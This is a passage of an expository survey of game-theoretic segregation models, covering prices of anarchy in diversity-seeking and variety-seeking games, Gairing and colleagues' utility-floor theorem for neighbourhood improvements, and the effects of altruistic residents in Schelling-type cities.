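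The price of anarchy by colourful edges depends more on what agents want. On a δ-regular graph, two difference-seeking agents of different types would trade places if they had fewer than δ neighbours of other types in total. In equilibrium, the average agent therefore has at least about δ/2 such neighbours, and the price of anarchy is at most about 2. Binary agents gain nothing from having more than one neighbour of another type. The table gives the price of anarchy by colourful edges on a torus, a grid whose opposite edges are joined so that every home has four neighbours.

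| Kind of agent | Two types | Three types |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 4 | 6 |
| Difference-seeking | 5/3 | between 3/2 and 2 |
| Variety-seeking | 4 | 24/7 |

In the worst equilibrium of variety-seeking agents with three types, the average agent has only 1.17 neighbours of other types out of four. For neighbourhood variety on any graph, and for evenness on regular graphs, the price of anarchy can be as high as the number of types, t, for all three kinds of agents, so the guarantee weakens as t grows.

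Li and colleagues also simulated swaps on a torus with two to nine types. They started either from a random placement or from a segregated one, which they produced by first letting agents seek their own type. Diversity-seeking swaps effectively removed segregation from both starting points, but high evenness was hard to achieve. Difference-seeking agents produced more exposed agents and colourful edges, while variety-seeking agents produced more neighbourhood variety and evenness.

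### When variety-seeking agents can jump

A difference-seeking red agent is fully satisfied when all her neighbours are blue, even though that neighbourhood is not very diverse. For this reason, *Variety-Seeking Jump Games on Graphs* (Narayanan, Opatrny and colleagues, 2025) studies agents who care how many types are among their neighbours and who can move to empty homes.

When some homes are empty, agents' moves can cycle. In one example, every home has three neighbouring homes and three homes are empty. A red agent with only blue neighbours jumps to a home with two other types next to it. Her departure leaves a blue agent with only green neighbours, so the blue agent jumps too, which leaves a green agent with only red neighbours. After the green agent jumps, the red agent again has only one other type next to her and returns to her first home. The other two agents then return to theirs,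 which restores the original arrangement.

Narayanan and colleagues prove that moves always end if any one of these conditions holds:

- There are only two types.
- Only one home is empty.
- No home has more than two neighbours.
- Every home has exactly three neighbours and two homes are empty.

With two types, an agent moves only if all her neighbours, if any, are of her own type. Her neighbours lose nothing when she leaves, and she gains 1, so welfare rises with every move and an equilibrium must exist. Equilibria also exist on all trees and on large tori, whatever the number of empty homes. Whether every such game has an equilibrium is an open question.

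The price of anarchy by welfare is exactly

$$\frac{n(k-1)}{n-n_{\max}+1},$$

where n_max is the size of the largest type. Some empty home is next to an agent, say a red one. Every agent who isn't red could get at least 1 by jumping there, so she must already have at least 1, and at least one red agent has a neighbour of another type. No agent can have more than k − 1. For 100 agents in four equal types, the formula gives 300/76, or about 3.9. If 97 of the agents are red and the other three types have one member each, it gives 75.

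If outcomes are measured by the number of colourful edges (links between agents of different types), the price of anarchy can grow in proportion to n even when all types are equal in size. Suppose 100 homes form a ring, another 100 are all linked to each other, and one link joins the two areas. If 50 red and 50 blue agents live on the ring in alternating same-colour pairs, everyone has a neighbour of the other colour. With two types, that gives the highest possible utility, so nobody moves. The ring has 50 colourful edges, while the same agents would have 2,500 in the other area.

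This factor of 50 arises because the second area has more links, and it is a poor measure of segregation. In both areas all 100 agents are exposed, welfare is 100, and about half of all links between agents are colourful (50 of 100 on the ring and 2,500 of 4,950 in the other area). If all homes have δ neighbours and the types are equal in size, the ratio is at most 2δ, and on a ring with two types it is 2.

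The price of stability can be arbitrarily close to 3/2 by both measures, and may be higher. Suppose 100 red agents live in homes that are each linked to Q, S and T, where a blue, a green and a yellow agent live respectively. S and T are linked to each other and to an empty home. The blue agent has only red neighbours, so she jumps to the empty home, where she has one green and one yellow neighbour. Her utility rises by 1, but each of the 100 red agents now has one fewer type among its neighbours. Welfare falls from 305 to 208, and no equilibrium has welfare above 213. Narayanan and colleagues could not find a matching upper bound.

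### Whose goal should count?

An argument for welfare is that it counts what the agents want. When agents prefer neighbours of their own type, none of them wants exposure to the other type, so integration is a goal from outside the model and needs its own justification. A planner who wanted the most colourful edges on the ring of eight would choose the alternating order, in which no agent has a neighbour of her own colour and welfare is 0. She would also have to stop the agents from trading places.

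One reason to judge outcomes by integration is that utility in these games depends only on the mixture an agent meets at her own school or home. It omits any effect of segregation on children's later lives or on the rest of the city. If those effects are large, the assignment with the highest welfare in the model may not be best for the people it describes. Gadea Harder and colleagues call school desegregation a pressing problem and hope that research on their game will help identify ways to achieve it.

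The choice matters most for the games that Gadea Harder and colleagues used to show how bad an equilibrium can be. In the example with 104 agents and τ = 1, both of these assignments are equilibria:

| | Each colour on its own escape | 100 agents on the shared resource |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 104 | 54 |
| Exposed agents | 0 | 100 |
| Colourful edges | 0 | 2,500 |

The mixed equilibrium is close to the worst that any game allows when judged by welfare. When judged by degree of integration, it is within 4 per cent of the best possible assignment, and the separated equilibrium is the worst possible. The two measures give opposite results because at τ = 1 all the welfare an equilibrium loses comes from mixing.

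The conflict between integration and satisfaction is much weaker at low thresholds. In the miniature city, mixing the schools raises the number of families exposed to the other group from zero to six of the eight, and everyone is satisfied either way. If people object only to being outnumbered, a planner can use integration to choose between equilibria without reducing welfare. However, the families in that city moved to the segregated equilibrium on their own.

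## Changing the game so that its equilibria are better

A planner who cannot assign people to places can still change what the places offer, or hope that people give some weight to one another's welfare. If utility depends only on the mixture of two types, every assignment achieves at least half of the optimal welfare, so the room for improvement is limited. When crowding matters, selfish outcomes can be arbitrarily bad.

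Gairing and colleagues study a city of this kind, in which neighbourhood i has room for c_i residents and a curve gives each resident's utility at each population. The curve can rise and then fall, because a neighbourhood with too few people cannot support buses, shops or a school, and one with too many has traffic, noise and high rents. It must be concave and never negative. Residents are all of one type, and each is too small to affect anyone's utility by moving alone.

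### How a small improvement can ruin a city

Suppose a city has two neighbourhoods, East and West, each with room for the whole population, which has size 1. In both, utility is δ when the neighbourhood is empty, 1 when half the population lives there and 0 when everyone does, and it is linear in between. Let δ be 0.01. The only equilibrium is an even split, in which everyone has utility 1.

The city now improves West, which raises utility there by 2δ at every population. Residents of East have a utility of 1 and could get 1.02 in West, so they start to leave. When a share ξ of the population is left in East, utility is δ + 2ξ(1 − δ) there and 2δ + 2ξ in West. Both fall as ξ falls, but utility stays higher in West, so East empties. Everyone then has a utility of 0.02 in an overcrowded West, and nobody returns because an empty East offers only 0.01.

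The even split is still optimal and would now have a welfare of 1 + δ. The price of anarchy in this city is (1 + δ)/(2δ), which is 50.5 for δ = 0.01 and grows without limit as δ approaches 0. Gairing and colleagues compare the collapse to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey longer. The same improvement in East would make the two neighbourhoods equal again and give everyone 1.02.

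The even split is a 1.02-approximate equilibrium after the improvement, so residents who ignored gains of 2 per cent would not have moved.

### A floor under the worst cases

Gairing and colleagues measure the cost of an improvement by the area between the old curve and the new one, so raising West's curve by 0.02 over populations from 0 to 1 costs 0.02. They prove that in any city, for any ε between 0 and 1, improvements that cost at most 0.81ε² times the city's original optimum can ensure that every equilibrium has a welfare of at least ε times that optimum.

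The method raises utility only in neighbourhoods that are nearly empty or nearly full. In an example calculated here, ten neighbourhoods each have room for 100 people, and utility is 0 in an empty or full neighbourhood and 1 in a half-full one. With 500 people, the optimum puts 50 in each neighbourhood, for a welfare of 500. But if five neighbourhoods are full and five are empty, everyone has a utility of 0 and nobody gains by moving.

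Suppose we set a minimum utility of 0.1 in five of the neighbourhoods. Their utility curves were below 0.1 only for the first five and last five residents, so this adds two triangles with a base of 5 and a height of 0.1 under each curve. The total added area is 2.5, or 0.5% of the optimal welfare. In any equilibrium, either these five neighbourhoods are full and their 500 residents each have a utility of at least 0.1, or one of them has room and nobody in the city accepts less than 0.1. In both cases, welfare is at least 50, a tenth of the optimum.

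In general, let h be the highest utility a neighbourhood can offer and c its capacity. Because the curve is concave, it never lies below the two straight lines that run from zero at either end up to the peak. These lines are below εh for only a fraction ε of the possible populations, so a floor of εh costs at most

$$\tfrac12\cdot \varepsilon c\cdot \varepsilon h=\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2 ch.$$

Putting a floor under every neighbourhood could be too expensive, so the planner has to choose. The choice depends on ch, the welfare a neighbourhood would have if it were full and all its residents had the peak utility:

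- If some neighbourhood's ch is at least 0.618 times the optimum, improve only that one, and set its floor at ε times the optimum divided by c.
- Otherwise, rank the neighbourhoods by peak utility and go down the list until their values of ch add up to at least the optimum. Give each of these a floor of ε times its own peak.

In the first case, if the improved neighbourhood is full in equilibrium, its c residents have a total utility of at least ε times the optimum. If it has room, everyone in the city gets at least the floor, and the city has at least c people, so the total is again at least ε times the optimum. (A capacity larger than the population can be cut to the population without changing anything.) If ch is λ times the optimum, the floor is ε/λ times the peak, so it costs at most ε²/(2λ) times the optimum. Since λ is at least 0.618, this is at most 0.81ε² times the optimum.

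In the second case, if all the improved neighbourhoods are full, their residents have total utility at least ε times the sum of the ch values, which is at least ε times the optimum. Otherwise, let j be the highest-ranked improved neighbourhood with room. The neighbourhoods above j are full, and each of their residents gets at least ε times their neighbourhood's peak utility. Everyone else gets at least ε times j's peak, since otherwise they would move to j. The optimum is at most the welfare from filling the neighbourhoods above j at their peak utilities and giving everyone else j's peak, so welfare is at least ε times the optimum.

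The cost in this case is at most ½ε² times the sum of the ch values. That sum was below the optimum before the last neighbourhood joined the list, and that neighbourhood added less than 0.618 times the optimum, so the cost is again at most 0.81ε² times the optimum. The cut-off 0.618, which is the golden ratio minus one, makes the bounds in the two cases equal.

### What the guarantee is worth

Gairing and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a budget of $100 million. With ε = 1/10, this is enough to guarantee that every equilibrium is worth at least $1.235 billion in a city whose optimum is worth about $12.35 billion. Cash handouts with the same effect would cost more than a billion dollars. The advantage over handouts shrinks as the guarantee rises, because doubling the guaranteed welfare quadruples the cost.

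The $1.235 billion is a minimum for total welfare, so a city that already does better may gain nothing, and the floor can even create a bad equilibrium. For example, the original East and West have only one equilibrium, with a welfare of 1. The rule for ε = 1/10 puts a floor of 0.1 under West. If everyone then lived in West, they would have 0.1 each and would not leave for an empty East, which offers 0.01. The floor therefore raises this city's price of anarchy from 1 to 10, although residents who start from the even split will stay there.

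The rule also doesn't find the best investment. After the collapse, it would give West a floor of 0.101 at a cost of about 0.003, raising welfare from 0.02 to 0.101. Improving East as much as West would cost 0.02 and raise welfare to 1.02.

Gairing and colleagues give a larger example of such a well-aimed improvement. A region of a million people has an inner city with room for a million and ten suburbs with room for 100,000 each. When every area is half full, utility is 100 in the inner city and 101 in the suburbs, so people leave the inner city until it is 16 per cent full, the suburbs are 84 per cent full and everyone has a utility of 49. Raising the inner city's utility curve by 7 when it is empty, by 1 when it is half full and by nothing when it is full brings them back, and everyone then has a utility of 101. By my calculation, the area between the original and raised curves is about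 2 per cent of the optimum. Gairing and colleagues chose the curves to reproduce the hollowing-out of American inner cities, so the example shows that the mechanism is possible, not that it caused the decline of any particular city.

To show that the cost must grow with ε², they use a city with a population of 1 and two neighbourhoods that can each hold everyone. In one, utility falls linearly from 1 when it is empty to 0 when it is full. In the other, utility is always 0. The optimal welfare is 1/4, with half the people in the better neighbourhood, but in equilibrium everyone lives there and gets 0. Guaranteeing a welfare of ε/4 requires a utility floor of ε/4 there, which costs ½(ε/4)² = ε²/32, or 0.125ε² times the optimum. It is an open question whether the true constant is nearer to 0.125 or to 0.81.

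This lower bound needs a condition that Gairing and colleagues do not state. Without it, a planner could raise utility only for populations between 99.99 and 100 per cent of capacity, and everyone would still end up in the better neighbourhood with utility ε/4, at almost no cost. The bound holds if an improvement may not make a neighbourhood's utility increase as it fills up at any population level where it did not before.

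The result depends even more on how costs are measured. Gairing and colleagues argue that a school or a playground costs about the same to build in a crowded neighbourhood as in a sparse one, and that their results change only by a constant factor otherwise. But a floor is cheap because the planner pays to raise utility at only a few population levels, while every resident benefits if the population is at one of them. In the city with ten neighbourhoods, the planner pays for the last five places, and all 100 residents of a full neighbourhood gain. A new park would probably raise utility at every population. Raising the five curves by 0.1 at every population would cost 50, which is as much as the welfare it guarantees and no better than handing out cash. The theorem therefore suits measures that work mainly at the extremes, such as keeping a bus line open in a neighbourhood with few residents.

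### Residents who count other people's gains

In *Competition between collective and individual dynamics* (2009), Grauwin, Bertin and colleagues had already studied the same kind of city, but they changed how residents decide to move instead of changing the neighbourhoods. Their city has many blocks of flats, and half of all flats are empty. A resident's utility rises from 0 in an empty block to 1 in a half-full one, then falls to m in a full one, where m is between 0 and 1. She decides whether to move by adding her own gain to α times the total change in everyone else's utility. She is selfish if α = 0 and counts everyone equally if α = 1.

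If every block is half full, everyone has utility 1 and nobody wants to move, so the optimum is an equilibrium. But in the model, residents occasionally make mistakes. Suppose m is 0.5 and one person leaves a half-full block of 100 flats by mistake. The 49 who remain have utility 0.98 and could each get 0.99 in another half-full block. Each departure makes leaving more attractive to those who remain, and the block empties.

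Grauwin and colleagues predict the long-run outcome with a *linking function*, which is Rosenthal's potential applied to blocks. For a large block, this function is the area under the utility curve up to the block's density (the fraction of its flats that are occupied). When residents rarely make mistakes, the city spends nearly all its time in the states where the sum of this function over all blocks is highest.

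Since the number of residents is fixed, we can look for the density with the highest linking function per resident. At a density of 1/2 it is 0.5. For m = 0.5 and a density ρ above 1/2, it is

$$\frac32-\frac{\rho}{2}-\frac{3}{8\rho},$$

which is highest at ρ = √3/2, or about 0.87. Grauwin, Hunt and colleagues (2011), in *Effective Free Energy for Individual Dynamics*, derive the same density. The residents of a large city therefore crowd into 58 per cent of the blocks and have a utility of 0.63 each. In the 2009 paper's simulation, with 36 blocks of 100 flats, they gathered in 20 blocks at a density of 0.9, where utility is 0.6. Selfish moves thus cost them about 40 per cent of the utility they would have in half-full blocks.

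When residents have some concern for others, the city maximises a mixture of 1 − α parts linking function and α parts welfare. Suppose the density of the occupied blocks rises slightly above 1/2. Per resident, the linking function rises at a rate of 1 and welfare falls at a rate of 2(1 − m). Crowding therefore stops when 2(1 − m)α is at least 1 − α, which gives

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{3-2m}.$$

This threshold is 1/3 for m = 0 and 1/2 for m = 0.5. Smaller weights also help when m = 0.5, as these figures calculated from the same formulas show:

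| Weight on others, α | Density of occupied blocks | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.50 | 1 |

If full blocks are only slightly unpleasant, a little altruism can have no effect. For m = 0.8, the occupied blocks stay completely full until α reaches 0.2, and they become half full only when α reaches 0.71.

In other games, the weight needed can be far smaller, or no weight may be enough. The first resident to leave East for the improved West gains 0.02 while the others lose 1.99 in total, so a weight of just over 1 per cent would keep her in East. The free agent in the six-agent example gains 0.1 by leaving the optimum while the others lose 0.2 in total, so she stays if α is at least 1/2. But in the example with four agents and three resources, even complete altruists would be stuck at the worse equilibrium, because no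 single move from it raises welfare.

We can also read α as a tax that makes a mover pay for a fraction α of the harm she does to others. To set this tax, a government would need to know the composition of every mover's old and new blocks, which Grauwin, Goffette-Nagot and Jensen (2012), in *Dynamic models of residential segregation*, call rather utopian. They propose a simpler tax for a city with two types and few empty flats, where utility depends on the density of a resident's own type. Everyone whose type fills more than half of her block's flats pays θ times the excess over one half. This is equivalent to lowering m by θ/2, so θ = 2m is enough to prevent segregation. The tax is steep, because at that rate someone in a block full of her own type pays m, which is all the utility she has there.

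### When only some residents are altruists

In the models so far, all residents have had the same concern for others. *Giant catalytic effect of altruists in Schelling's segregation model* (Jensen, Matreux and colleagues, 2018) mixes selfish residents with a few complete altruists (α = 1). It sets m = 0 and fills 40 per cent of the flats. Without altruists, the selfish residents reach a utility of about 0.59.

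Altruists leave crowded blocks because this benefits their neighbours, and they gather in a sparsely populated block. Once that block offers more than the crowded ones, selfish residents move in. When it is more than half full, the altruists leave and start again elsewhere, and each round leaves the crowded blocks a little less crowded. Reaching the optimum takes only enough altruists to fill half of one block, however many blocks there are. With 100 blocks of 200 flats each, 100 altruists among 8,000 residents are enough, while fewer than about 58 have no effect. Simulations matched these predictions.

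The result depends on residents being able to move between any two blocks. *Intriguing effects of underlying star topology in Schelling's model with blocks* (Su, Xiong and Zhang, 2020) allows moves only between a central block and the outer ones. Selfish residents then reach nearly optimal welfare on their own. They leave the sparsest outer blocks for the centre and move on to fuller outer blocks, until every occupied block is about half full. Altruists in the sparse blocks stay, because moving into the crowded centre would lower total utility. Average utility therefore falls steadily as the share of altruists grows, to about 0.8 when all residents are altruists.

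Results on altruism in congestion games are mixed too. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) covers games in which each player uses one resource with linear costs. If a fraction α of the players are complete altruists and the rest are selfish, the price of anarchy is at most (4 − 2α)/(3 − α), which falls from 4/3 with no altruists to 1.2 when half the players are altruists and 1 when all are. But Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, found that altruists can increase congestion when drivers choose routes through a network, for example if self-driving cars minimise total travel time and human drivers minimise their own. The possible harm is greatest when exactly half of the traffic is altruistic, and it vanishes as that fraction approaches 0 or 1.

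### Residents who avoid harming their new neighbours

Most people could not work out how a move would affect a whole city. *Extending Schelling's segregation model from self orientation to social orientation* (Yu and Jin, 2025) simulates residents who look only at the neighbours they would join. The residents live on Schelling's board, with 32 by 32 squares, a fifth of them empty. They are satisfied when at least half of their neighbours are of their own type, and only dissatisfied residents move. Under the simplest rule, a resident moves only to a home that would satisfy her and where her arrival would make no satisfied neighbour dissatisfied. Under the most demanding rule, the number of satisfied neighbours must not fall, and she picks the home that leaves the fewest neighbours dissatisfied.

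Everyone ended up satisfied under every rule, including Schelling's, so the rules differ only in how segregated the result is and how much moving it takes. Yu and Jin measure segregation as the number of neighbouring pairs of the same type minus the number of mixed pairs, divided by the number of residents. Over 10,000 runs, this index averaged 2.38 with selfish residents, 2.19 under the simplest rule and 2.08 under the most demanding one. Moves per resident fell from 0.56 with selfish residents to 0.49 under the simplest rule and 0.47 under the most demanding one.

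The gain in integration is modest, perhaps partly because the rules ignore the neighbours a resident leaves behind. By this report's calculation, the most demanding rule lowers the average share of like neighbours from about 87 to 82 per cent if the empty homes are spread evenly. The rules also need vacancies. With only 5 per cent of homes empty, all the considerate rules took longer to settle than Schelling's and could leave some residents dissatisfied, though fewer than one in a thousand.

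### From one population to two

Except for the tax on majorities and the simulations by Yu and Jin, these results concern a single population that cares about crowding, while Schelling studied two groups. Gairing and colleagues connect the two settings by treating the empty places in a neighbourhood as homes of a second group, and they regard the models as equivalent for analysis.

The equivalence requires the second group to go wherever the first group's moves push it. In the example of East and West, if the second group fills the empty places, someone from the first group can move from East to West only by trading homes with a member of the second. Suppose both groups have the same preferences about the density of their own group. At the even split, the second-group member in West has 1.02 and would have at most 1 in East, so she refuses to trade and the collapse never starts.

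Grauwin and colleagues (2009) say that a two-group model cannot formally be reduced to two one-group models, because the groups compete for the same flats. They still calculate the outcome when each group cares only about its own density. At low α, every block has only one group. Above the threshold, each group either fills half of a block or is absent from it.

For more general preferences, the 2012 paper shows that when there are empty flats, a linking function exists if and only if one more green neighbour changes a red resident's utility by as much as one more red neighbour changes a green resident's. Schelling's residents meet this condition if they want half of their neighbours to be like them, but generally not if they want some other share. Grauwin and colleagues also cite surveys in which Black Americans favoured mixed neighbourhoods and white Americans favoured all-white ones, which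 violates the condition. The condition is not needed when almost no flats are empty, because the number of residents of one type in a block then determines the number of the other.
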